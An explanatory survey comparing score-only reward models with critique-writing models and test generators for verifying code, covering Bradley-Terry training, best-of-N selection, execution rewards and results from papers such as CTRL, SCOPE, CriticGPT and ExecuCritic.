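# Score-only reward models and generative critique models for verifying code

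## What reward models, critics and unit tests are

Language models write both correct and incorrect programs, and the incorrect ones tend to look just as tidy. A verifier is a model that judges an answer after it has been written. A score-only reward model is a verifier that reads a problem and a candidate answer and returns one number, or a fixed set of numbers, and no text. A generative verifier is a language model that judges by writing. One that writes feedback in prose is usually called a critic, and one that writes runnable tests is a test generator. Score-only and generative verifiers usually start from the same sort of pretrained language model and differ in its last layer.

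### The last layer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, split such a model into two parts. The backbone, which is nearly all of the network, turns the text so far into a hidden state *h*, a long list of numbers. The output layer is a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying each row by *h* gives every token a raw value *z*, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

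p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. To generate text, the model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the computation again, repeating this hundreds of times for a page of code.

A score-only reward model keeps the backbone and drops the output layer. In its place sits a score head, in the simplest case a single row of weights *w* and a constant *b*:

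r = w · h + b

Here *h* is the hidden state at the last token of the answer, after the backbone has processed both the problem and the program. In *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, Nadaf (2026) describes the change as replacing a distribution over some 50,000 tokens with a single number. One of the two models that Nadaf examined has a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so its score head has 4,096 weights and perhaps a constant. The head of the other, ArmoRM, always outputs 19 numbers, one for each of 19 fixed objectives.

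This design is still in ordinary use. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for cultural norms, adds a randomly initialised head of exactly this form to two small Qwen3 models, then trains head and backbone together. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly deeper head, with two layers instead of one. In both cases, the model reads each answer once and returns a number without generating any text.

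### What the training teaches

A fresh score head returns noise. The usual way to train it needs pairs of answers to the same problem, one marked as better, and a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for contests between two items. Their model gives each item a hidden strength *p*, and the chance that item *i* beats item *j* is p_i / (p_i + p_j). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through what follows. If the strength is exp(r), where *r* is the score, the chance becomes sigmoid(r_i − r_j), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising

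loss = −log sigmoid(r(good) − r(bad))

The loss trains the model to give the better of two answers the higher score. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better answer is ahead by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2 points. Pairs in the wrong order therefore change the weights much more than pairs the model already separates well.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. A score of 3.2 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same problem.

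For code, a builder can use tests instead of human taste to define "good", pairing a program that passes its tests with one that fails them. Montgomery and colleagues did the equivalent for mathematics, comparing every correct answer in a group with every incorrect one and adding a small penalty to keep the scores near zero. Another common method labels each answer separately as correct or incorrect and trains the model as a classifier, so that the score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the prevalent approach for reasoning problems. If the estimates are accurate, a score of 0.9 from such a model can be interpreted without comparing it with the scores of other answers.

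### What people use verifiers for

Best-of-N selection is the simpler of the two main uses. A model writes N candidate programs for one problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system keeps the program with the highest score. This does not change the model that writes the programs. If all N programs are wrong, even a perfect verifier will select a wrong one.

As N grows, the pool is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that an imperfect verifier scores very highly. Montgomery and colleagues measured both the benefit of a verifier and this problem on AIME2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. The model that wrote the answers got 51.9% right with a single answer. Choosing the best of 32 answers with a score-only verifier raised that to 60.8%, but taking the most common of the 32 answers, with no verifier, gave 66.6%. Voting this way is harder with programs because two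 correct programs seldom match character for character, which is one reason verifiers matter more for code than for mathematics.

The other main use is as a source of reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the writing model itself. The model writes answers to practice problems, each answer receives a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of well-rewarded answers more probable and those of poorly rewarded answers less probable. The basic update in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* multiplies the direction that makes the chosen tokens more likely by a single number for how good the result was, so text cannot take the place of that number. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models of every type, including those that write at length, need to end in a numerical output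 before a training algorithm can use them efficiently.

Code can also get its reward from running the program, which isn't possible for most kinds of writing. An execution reward is a training reward based on running a program on tests, without any learned judgement. It is usually 1 if the program passes all of them and 0 otherwise. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that execution gives the most faithful reward for program writing wherever compiler or test results are available, but that this reward is sparse. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) explains that a whole program is often reduced to one pass-or-fail bit, so the training algorithm has to work out which of the program's many tokens to credit or blame.

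An execution reward also requires somebody to have written the tests. A unit test pairs an input to a program with the output the program should give. The expected output defines what is correct, and software engineers call whatever supplies it the test oracle. Programming problems often include a few example tests in the problem statement, while a larger, hidden set is used for grading. *CodeRL* (2022), an early system that trained a code-writing model by reinforcement learning, ran its candidate programs on the example tests and cautioned that a program that passes those can still fail the hidden ones.

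### One wrong program, four verdicts

Suppose the task is to return the median of a list of numbers, and a model submits this Python program:

```python
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[(len(s) - 1) // 2]
```

The program sorts the list and returns the middle element, which is correct when the length is odd. When the length is even, the median is the mean of the two middle elements, but this program returns the lower one. Four verifiers of different types might respond to it as follows (the score is made up).

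| Output | Verdict on the median program | What a reader or a program can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | −0.8 | A program can rank this candidate against others for the same task. |
| Single Yes/No token | No | A program can discard the candidate, or rank it by the probability of "Yes". |
| Critique | "For a list of even length, the function returns the lower middle element. It should return the mean of the two middle elements." | A programmer, or a model that revises code, can find the faulty line and repair it. |
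| Unit test | `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` | A computer can run it on this candidate, which returns 2 and fails, and on every other candidate for the task. |

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) train critics to help repair programs. They reward a critique according to how well a separate, fixed model corrects its own program after reading it.

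The unit test is the only one of the four that a machine can apply without judging anything, and a system can rank candidates by running many such tests and counting the passes. The value of this ranking depends on the tests. `median([1,2,3]) == 2` is a correct test, but the faulty program passes it, so a test set with only odd-length lists would produce a false pass, meaning that the verifier accepts a wrong program. A test with a wrong expected output can cause a false alarm, where the verifier rejects a correct program. For example, `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2` rejects every correct program and also passes the faulty one. This mistake would be easy to make, since Python's standard library deliberately includes a function, `median_low`, that returns the lower middle element. The submitted program is wrong only because the task asks for the ordinary median, which the table's test makes clear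 by expecting 2.5.

The single Yes/No token looks as if it belongs with the critique and the test, because a language model produces it through its normal output layer. In the simplest verifier that Zhang and colleagues build, the model receives the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the probability of "Yes" serves as the score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, file such models under "generative" but note that their output is a scalar all the same. The softmax formula shows how close the resemblance is. Divide the probability of "Yes" by that of "No" and the two denominators cancel. The logarithm of what remains is

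(row for "Yes" − row for "No") · h

which is a weighted sum of the hidden state, just like *r*. The weights happen to come from the vocabulary matrix instead of a new head. Razin and colleagues studied how well score heads carry over to unfamiliar answers, and they report that their main conclusions hold for the Yes-token variant too. So the single token is generative in form, but it tells its reader no more than a score would.

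This variant can still write something before it gives its score. Zhang and colleagues also train verifiers that write their reasons before the final "Yes" or "No", and they show both kinds of output side by side for one school arithmetic problem. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both, but the solution being checked treated $10 as the price of both and charged $8 for the pair. The score-only model gave this wrong solution 0.999. The model that wrote its reasons marked the step as incorrect, calculated that the pair costs $16, and gave a score of 0.0015, averaged over several written attempts. Zhang and colleagues chose the example to make their point, so it illustrates what each output looks like but is little evidence of how often either model is right.

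### Names in the literature

Papers call score-only reward models "discriminative", "scalar" or "non-generative", with nearly the same meaning. Liu and colleagues switch between the first two within a few lines, but their "discriminative" group also includes implicit reward models, which have no score head. An implicit reward model computes its score from how much more probable an answer is under a language model than under an earlier reference version of that model. It keeps the language model's output layer and, as Razin and colleagues point out, can write answers as well as score them. Other models return both a critique and a number, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) calls these "semi-scalar".

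"Critic" is the term most likely to mislead. In reinforcement learning it has long meant a network that returns numbers. The critic in *CodeRL* gives each token of a program a value based on the predicted chance of passing the unit tests, and writes no feedback. Xie and colleagues, however, train critics that write prose feedback, and Cao and He train one that predicts pass or fail and adds a short diagnosis.

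## Why a score cannot carry feedback, and which tasks need text

The backbone of a score-only reward model may well contain, in its hidden activations, the fact that the median program mishandles lists of even length, but someone who sees only the score cannot recover that fact. People who want written verification and people who think scores are enough agree on the reasons.

### What the number leaves out

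The simplest reason a score-only reward model cannot give written feedback is that it lacks the output layer that generates text. Whatever its backbone has computed about the code, and however it is prompted, it can output only a number. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the text layer alongside the score head.

More goes missing at the receiving end. Suppose a second candidate for the median task looks like this:

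```python
def median(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    return (xs[(n - 1) // 2] + xs[n // 2]) / 2
```

This program averages the two middle elements correctly but never sorts the list, while the earlier program sorts the list but never averages. They need different repairs, but a reward model could easily give both −0.8, because training on pairs of right and wrong programs does not teach it to distinguish between wrong programs. Any function that takes only the score must then return the same advice for both, so it cannot return "sort the list" for one and "average the middle two" for the other.

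This proof assumes that the recipient sees only the score. A recipient who also has the program may find the fault by reading it, in which case the score has contributed only a hint that a fault exists. Much of the disagreement about repair is about how much that hint helps.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same problem, so adding a constant to all of a problem's scores leaves the loss unchanged, and this constant can differ between problems. The loss therefore does not prevent a model from giving 2.0 to a wrong program for one problem and −0.8 to a correct program for another. Without a threshold, a reader cannot tell from a raw score even whether a program is wrong, and a threshold that works for one problem may not work for another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration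 layer to turn these scores into probabilities. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) goes further and doubts that pairwise comparisons imply any true numerical reward beyond the ordering.

In practice, best-of-N selection may return the least bad of several bad answers without any warning. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, fix this by changing the training data. Their labellers can reject every answer on offer, and the model treats rejection as an option with a score of zero. An answer's score then becomes

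R = log P(choose this answer) − log P(reject all)

A positive score means that the answer is acceptable, and the ranking of answers does not change. In a test on film-review text, a threshold of this kind let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers. For code, a classifier trained on pass-or-fail labels provides a zero point more directly. Builders can therefore remove the free constant, which is a defect of one training method, but fixing the missing output layer or the collisions between scores requires changing what the model returns.

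### Four ways round the limit

A 32-bit score has about four billion possible values, so in principle each value could stand for a different repair note. Language models do something similar when their output layer turns a few thousand hidden numbers into words, which works because training has fitted that layer to those numbers. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the fact that one answer is better than another, so it doesn't reward a model for encoding a repair note in the score, and no decoder is trained to read one. A designer could train the model and a decoder together, but the decoder would then be a text generator, and the whole system would be a generative verifier that passes its critique through a single number.

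Repeated queries are a more practical route. A search program can change one line, get a new score, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat until it reaches a correct median function. It could also delete each line in turn to find which one lowers the score. But the edits, including the line that averages the middle elements, have to come from another model. The search also needs a score that rises as the code gets closer to a solution. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that a pass-or-fail reward gives no signal until the first solution is found, when the search is already over. They tested a model on programming questions that it had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. When they trained the model on the feedback from its failures as it went along, it matched the success rate of plain repeated sampling with a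 third of the attempts.

A reward model could also return several scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists compressing all qualities into one number as a weakness of Bradley-Terry models, and suggests separate heads for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. For the median program, such a model might return a high score for readability and a low one for correctness. This narrows down the problem, but the reader still has to find the faulty line. A value for every token, like the one the *CodeRL* critic produces, could also mark the return statement as suspect, but it would not contain the correction.

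Finally, a score-only model can rank critiques or tests that something else wrote, and a system built this way does deliver text. But as with best-of-N selection for programs, the model can only choose among the candidates it is given. If ten draft critiques all overlook lists of even length, ranking them cannot produce one that covers that case.

### How much faster words can teach

None of this shows how much the words missing from a score would help. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that tries an answer *a*, reads feedback *o* on it and never sees the reward. The learner considers a set of hypotheses, each of which (written η) describes the task fully enough to determine the reward and the feedback for every answer. A loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1 measures how badly a hypothesis fits the feedback,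 with 0 for a perfect fit, and the learner discards hypotheses that fit badly.

Their definition of feedback that discriminates between rewards requires a constant C > 0 such that, for the true hypothesis η, every rival η′ and every answer *a*,

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C · (expected ℓ(a, o, η′) − lowest expected ℓ for a)

The expectation is taken over the feedback that the true hypothesis would produce. The left side measures how wrong the rival is about the reward, and the right side measures how much worse it fits the feedback than the best hypothesis does. If the condition holds, a rival that predicts the wrong reward must also fit the feedback worse, so the learner can detect it by reading the feedback. A critique that ends in a reliable "correct" or "incorrect" meets the condition, but one that discusses only variable names does not.

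Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the length of the longest series of answers in which each answer's reward could still surprise a learner who has had feedback on all the earlier ones. They prove that this length is no greater for a learner who gets discriminating feedback than for one who observes the rewards themselves. The result is intuitive, because a learner who gets discriminating feedback could always extract the reward from the text and ignore the rest.

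The gain can be very large. Their example is a hidden solution of *L* steps, with |S| options at each step and a reward only if every step is right. The last column below shows the values for 10 options and 5 steps, without constant factors.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | 10 options, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | \|S\| × L | 50 |
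| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

With the reward alone, the learner has to try whole sequences. Knowing the position of the first mistake lets it get one step right before moving on to the next, and a correction removes the guessing within each step. By far the largest drop comes from the position, which is a number that a verifier could supply by scoring every step. The example is therefore a stronger argument against a single score for the whole answer than against numbers in general. The drop from 50 to 5 requires the content of a correction.

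The theorem also assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback, that the set of hypotheses includes the true one, and that the true hypothesis on average fits its own feedback at least as well as any rival. A critic that regularly invents bugs can break this last assumption. For random text, the measure of difficulty is infinite. Xu and colleagues concede that their measure is not a lower bound, since a task can be easy even when the measure is infinite. Their algorithm beat ordinary step-by-step prompting on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, but they did not test it on programs.

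### Training without the score

In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that reducing feedback to a single reward loses information during training. In their example, one critic finds an answer redundant but correct, and another finds an answer compact but full of typos. Both remarks might become a reward of 0.8, so the model cannot learn from the reward which fault its answer had. They add that mixed or uncertain remarks have no obvious numerical value, and that a reward scale that suits easy mathematics problems may not suit hard programming problems.

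Their alternative trains a model to produce an answer given the problem and the feedback that answer received. The training data includes both good and bad answers, each with its critique. At test time, the user supplies the praise a good answer would earn, and the model writes an answer to match. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism.

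The method was barely more accurate than training on scores. After further training on fresh feedback, it averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 38.4% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses only scores. The same model, GPT-5-nano, supplied both the critiques and the scores, so the comparison was fair. Scores discard information, but losing it may make little difference when a model only has to get the final answer right. Luo and colleagues did not test the method on code.

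### What the recipient does with the verdict

Whether a task needs text depends on how the verdict will be used. A system choosing among candidate programs sorts them and keeps the top one, so it needs scores that are comparable within one problem. It would have to convert a written critique into a score or a comparison before using it. To accept or reject a single program, a system needs a threshold as well as a score.

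A reinforcement learner multiplies its update by a number, so a score is enough to train it, though learning this way may be slow. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model that if a fraction ε of attempts succeeds, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate even one component of its update reliably. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it needs about a thousand attempts.

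Text can speed this up when the algorithm can use it. Hübotter and colleagues show the model the error messages and failed tests from its own program, then measure how the probability of each token it wrote changes. Training discourages the tokens that become less likely. On recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest questions, this method reached 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the generated answers. The advantage was slight for the smallest models and grew with model size. The text came from running programs, not from a critic, so the result supports rich feedback in general more than it supports critics.

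A programmer repairing code needs to know what to change, and a team building a test suite needs inputs with expected outputs. A ranking of programs provides neither. Someone who does not trust the verifier needs evidence they can check. Running the reward model again would only confirm that it returns −0.8. Given the test `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5`, they can run the program, see that it returns 2, and decide whether 2.5 is the right median without trusting the model that wrote the test. Such a test is better for showing that a program is wrong than for showing that it is right.

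| Task | What the recipient does | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among candidates | Sorts them and keeps the top one | A score |
| Accept or reject one program | Compares the verdict with a threshold | A score with a meaningful zero point, or a probability |
| Reward a learner | Multiplies an update by the verdict | A score, though text may speed up learning |
| Repair a program | Edits the code | A correction or a failing test, unless the repairer can find the fault alone |
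| Build a test suite | Runs it on this program and later ones | Inputs with expected outputs |
| Convince someone who distrusts the verifier | Checks the claim independently | A failing test, or a reason that the person can check |

### Does repair need the verifier's words?

The entry for repair is the least certain, because a repairer can always inspect the program itself. In *Self-Distillation Zero*, He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained models to revise their own answers from one bit of information. After a wrong answer, the model sees only its attempt and the sentence "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." The researchers kept the revisions that turned out correct, trained the model on them, and then taught it to write the improved answers at the first attempt. A four-billion-parameter model rose from 61.8% to 82.6% on LiveCodeBench, while GRPO reached 62.6% with the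 same questions and budget. The bit didn't show where the fault was, so the model had to learn to find it. On competition mathematics, revision added 1.1 points before the training and 5.0 points after its first stage.

Song and colleagues got the opposite result. On logic puzzles and mathematics, their model learned clearly less when they replaced written critiques with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. However, their critic had 235 billion parameters and the learner had 8 billion, so the critiques may have passed on knowledge that the learner lacked. The model trained by He and colleagues had no larger model to learn from.

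Direct comparisons on code repair also disagree. *FeedbackEval* (2025) gave models one attempt at each repair and found an average success rate of 53.1% with minimal feedback, 57.9% with test results and 62.9% with expert-style feedback written by a language model. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) found no such advantage for Java programs with logical faults. Simple feedback led to 86% correct repairs, test feedback to 82% and human feedback to 74%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A comparison of only 50 programs could easily miss a gap as large as the one in *FeedbackEval*. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of programs that control robots, compared feedback written for the right type of failure with feedback written for the wrong type. Feedback for the right type did 0.8 points worse, with a 95% interval from 6.3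 points worse to 4.8 points better. The failure types were coarse, so this is weak evidence about a critique that names the exact line.

Two studies suggest why the results vary. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023), GPT-4 repaired 1.58 times as many programs when people wrote the feedback as when it relied on its own. The human feedback was more accurate and more often proposed large changes. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023) found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, often produced irrelevant or mistaken feedback and then repaired the program correctly anyway. A critique seems to help when it contains something the repairer would not have found by rereading the program. As models get better at finding their own mistakes, a critic will be worth using only if it has knowledge the repairer lacks or examines the program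 more thoroughly.

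## Critics that write reasons and corrections

Language models can sometimes detect a flaw without putting it into words. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to imitate critiques that people had written, mostly of short summaries. They then compared how well a model told good answers from bad ones with how well its critiques identified the flaws. Even large models seemed to have relevant knowledge that they left out of their critiques. A model might, for example, give the median program a low probability of being correct but criticize its variable names. People who read the critiques still found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. The gap is a reason to train critics, since a model with unstated knowledge has room to improve, and to keep the score, which may reflect a flaw that the critique omits.

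OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as a reviewer would. Contractors then compared critiques of these programs. OpenAI trained a score-only reward model to predict their preferences and used its scores as the reward for training the critic. On code with mistakes ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a reviewer to try to fix correct code. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

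Human comparisons of critiques are expensive, so later work has looked for cheaper training signals. Supporters of critique models claim that writing out reasons leads to a more accurate verdict, and that reading a good critique leads to a better program. These two claims need separate evidence.

### Reasons before the verdict

A score-only model must judge whether a program is correct in a single pass through its network. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, suspect that this limits such models, because all the reasoning has to happen implicitly within that pass. A model that writes out its reasoning first can work out what the median program returns for a list of four numbers, write down the result, and compare it with the correct median in the next sentence.

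Zhang and colleagues built their verifiers, called GenRM, on the same idea. The single-token version ranked answers about as well as a score-only model or slightly better. The version that gives its reasons first writes K of these rationales, since any one may contain a mistake, and averages the results:

score = (1/K) × sum over all K rationales of p("Yes" given the problem, the solution and that rationale)

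If three rationales lead to probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is their average, 0.4. Averaging reduces the effect of one bad rationale but cannot remove a mistake that most rationales share. The main experiments used K = 32, and the compute needed to generate so much text is a large part of the later argument about which verifier to use.

Training this version takes many example rationales. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro write them and kept only those that reached the correct verdict. This filter was too weak by itself, because guessing gets a yes-or-no question right half the time, so a lot of bad reasoning passes. They therefore also gave Gemini a reference solution, which was any model-written solution with the correct final answer, because errors are easier to find with a correct solution to compare against. The verifier never received the reference, in training or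 in use, so it had to learn to find errors without one. For code, a program that passes its tests could serve as the reference.

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro solved 73% with a single answer and 93.4% when a nine-billion-parameter GenRM verifier chose among its answers. On two string tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, selection with GenRM raised a smaller model's score from 5% to 45.3%. A score-only verifier would also have improved on a single answer. Where Zhang and colleagues report results for both verifiers, GenRM's advantage is much smaller than these gains. Both verifiers were trained only on school arithmetic and chose among 32 answers. GenRM reached 56.1% on college mathematics, compared with 53.0% for the score-only verifier, and 91.1% on elementary mathematics, compared with 90.6%. Its advantage was larger on the harder subjects.

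Training also mattered, since Gemini 1.0 Pro did worse when Zhang and colleagues simply prompted it to act as the verifier than the weaker models trained on its rationales. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Zhang and colleagues also tested only mathematics and string tasks and left coding to future work, so the results are not direct evidence about verifying programs.

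GenRM has no score head. CLoud, the model that Ankner and colleagues built, has both a score head and a text layer. It writes a critique of an answer and then computes a score from the problem, the answer and the critique together. Training takes three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model.
2. It writes its own critiques of the training answers, and these replace the larger model's critiques in the data.
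3. The score head learns from these critiques with the Bradley-Terry loss, while the text layer continues to train on them.

The second step makes the critiques used in training resemble those the score head will receive in use. When Ankner and colleagues skipped it, accuracy fell by 5.60 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 3.03 points for one with 70 billion.

On RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs of answers with one marked as better, CLoud picked the better answer more often than an ordinary reward model, by 4.65 points at the smaller size and 5.84 at the larger. The benefit was smaller when the models chose the best of 16 answers to open-ended requests, where CLoud raised the win rate by 1.84 and 0.89 points. Some of the gain may come from extra teaching rather than from writing critiques, because both models learned from Llama-3.1-405B's preferences but only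 CLoud also learned from that model's critiques. Averaging over several critiques, which Zhang and colleagues relied on, helped CLoud only on reasoning questions and by at most 0.70 points.

Critic-RM, by Yu and colleagues, does not use the larger teacher. The model writes several critiques of each answer, and only those whose judgement agrees with the human preference are kept for training. The model is then trained both to write critiques and to predict scores, with the emphasis shifting from critiques to scores. Yu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 3.7% to 7.3% over ordinary reward models and prompted judges. But the filter checks only a critique's verdict and not its reasons, the same weakness that Zhang and colleagues found in their own filter.

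### Training a critic on the repairs it causes

A critique that improves the verdict may still be useless to a programmer. Xie and colleagues argue that raw test output is a poor guide to repair too, because it shows what went wrong at a low level without indicating how to fix it. They describe repair with two probabilities. Let p_fix be the chance that one round of critique and revision makes a wrong program correct, and p_keep the chance that a correct program survives the round. If a share *q* of programs is correct beforehand, the share afterwards is

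q′ = q × p_keep + (1 − q) × p_fix

In the simulation, a strong critic has p_keep = 0.9 and p_fix = 0.3. Starting from 10% correct programs, the formula gives 36% after one round and 52% after two. If the probabilities stayed constant, the share would level off at 75%, compared with only 33% for a weak critic with p_keep = 0.7 and p_fix = 0.15. A critic therefore has to leave correct programs alone as well as fix wrong ones, and invented bugs lower p_keep.

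The CTRL method trains a critic from Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model with 32 billion parameters. In the first stage, the model writes critiques with hints from running the program, such as error messages and failed tests, and then learns to produce those critiques without the hints. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-Coder uses each one to revise the program. Each critique receives the revised program's execution reward, which is 1 or 0. GRPO compares the rewards for critiques of the same program, so the critic learns nothing from a program if all of its revisions succeed or all fail. The training problems are the 18,820 programming contest questions that remained in the TACO collection after cleaning.

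The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems, after one round of revision. The last two columns are percentages of all programs. Where the critic did not see test results, it had only the problem and the program to work from.

| Feedback on the first program | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
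| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Critic after the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The fully trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them. After five rounds, the share of solved problems reached 16.24%.

The first stage raised the critic's F1 score for telling passing programs from failing ones, which penalises both missed and false verdicts, from 61.19 to 68.55. Yet the coder solved no more problems with the critic's help, because the critic now led it to break almost as many programs as it fixed. The second stage barely changed the F1 score, which reached 69.10, but it raised the share of solved problems by 3.4 points. The critic's ability to detect a faulty program and its ability to say something helpful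 about it therefore improved at different stages of training, which resembles the gap that Saunders and colleagues described.

The gains were smaller on other problems. On LiveCodeBench, one round with the trained critic raised Qwen2.5-Coder's result from 30.54% to 33.21%. When GPT-4o wrote the programs, the trained critic raised the result on CodeContests from 20.61% to 23.03%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored 33.39% with the trained critic and 35.36% with the untrained one. Xie and colleagues compared critics with one another and with test results, but they did not include a score-only verifier. It would be fair to compare five rounds of revision with a system that writes six programs and uses a score-only model to choose one.

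### Rewarding the form of a critique

Since CTRL's reward is either 0 or 1, most critiques of a hard problem receive a reward of 0. In *SCOPE*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a reward for the critique itself. Their critic starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lean proofs split a goal into smaller ones, and they hoped this approach would carry over to programming. The critic lists what a solution must do, explains where the draft falls short, and adds a checklist of edge cases, but it does not prove anything about the program.

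One example asks how many different three-digit even numbers can be formed from a set of digits. For the digits 0, 2 and 2, the answer is two (202 and 220), but the draft program also counted 022. Reflexion, an earlier method whose critic is given the failed tests, produced a long discussion that did not identify the mistake. The SCOPE critic identified the condition the program had violated, that the first digit must not be zero, and the coder needed only a small change.

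The reward has two parts. The first is the new critique's similarity to one that DeepSeek-V3, a larger model, wrote about the same draft, plus GPT-5.2's rating of how concise, specific and usable the new critique is. The second is the revised program's test score minus the draft's, with partial credit for progress on the tests. The training set had only 528 examples, taken from early versions of LiveCodeBench.

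| Method | LiveCodeBench, 175 newer problems | BigCodeBench (Hard), 148 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 36 | 51 |
| Reflexion | 64 | 54 |
| SCOPE critic before training | 64 | not reported |
| SCOPE critic after imitation only | 62 | 62 |
| SCOPE critic after imitation and reinforcement learning | 69 | 63 |

On LiveCodeBench, most of the improvement over the coder alone appeared before any training, when the critic had only been prompted to use the three-part format. BigCodeBench is the cleaner test because the training problems did not come from it. There, reinforcement learning with the new reward added one solved problem. SCOPE led Reflexion on that set because it solved 16 problems that Reflexion did not, while Reflexion solved 7 that SCOPE did not. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. Reflexion also used a different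 model, Qwen3-8B, as its critic, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did not test a score-only verifier either.

### A critic that has to agree with the tests

Cao and He did include one. In their system, ExecuCritic, a coder and a critic train together on the same programs, and the critic's score changes the coder's reward. The coder writes eight programs for each problem. GRPO gives each program an advantage *A*, which measures how far its execution reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. The system also expresses the critic's score as a number of standard deviations from the group's average, *S*, and adds it:

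adjusted advantage = A + 0.5 × ρ × S

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results within the group. It is higher when the critic ranks passing programs above failing ones. When the scores are uninformative, ρ is close to 0 and the critic has almost no effect. If the critic's ranking is worse than chance, ρ is negative and the added term changes sign.

Suppose two of the eight programs pass. Execution alone gives all six failing programs the same advantage, −0.58. If ρ is 0.7, a failing program that the critic scores one standard deviation above average gets −0.23, and one it scores one standard deviation below gets −0.93. The coder then learns to avoid the lower-scored program more strongly. The formula helps less when all eight programs fail, because the test results do not vary and the correlation is undefined.

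This formula does not use the critic's written critiques. Every token of a program still receives the same adjusted advantage, so the critic does not show the coder which line is at fault. After training, the critic ranks eight new programs, and the system runs the top three. If all three fail, the coder uses the critique of the highest-scoring failure to try again, for up to three rounds. To make these critiques accurate, Cao and He train the critic to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong library call.

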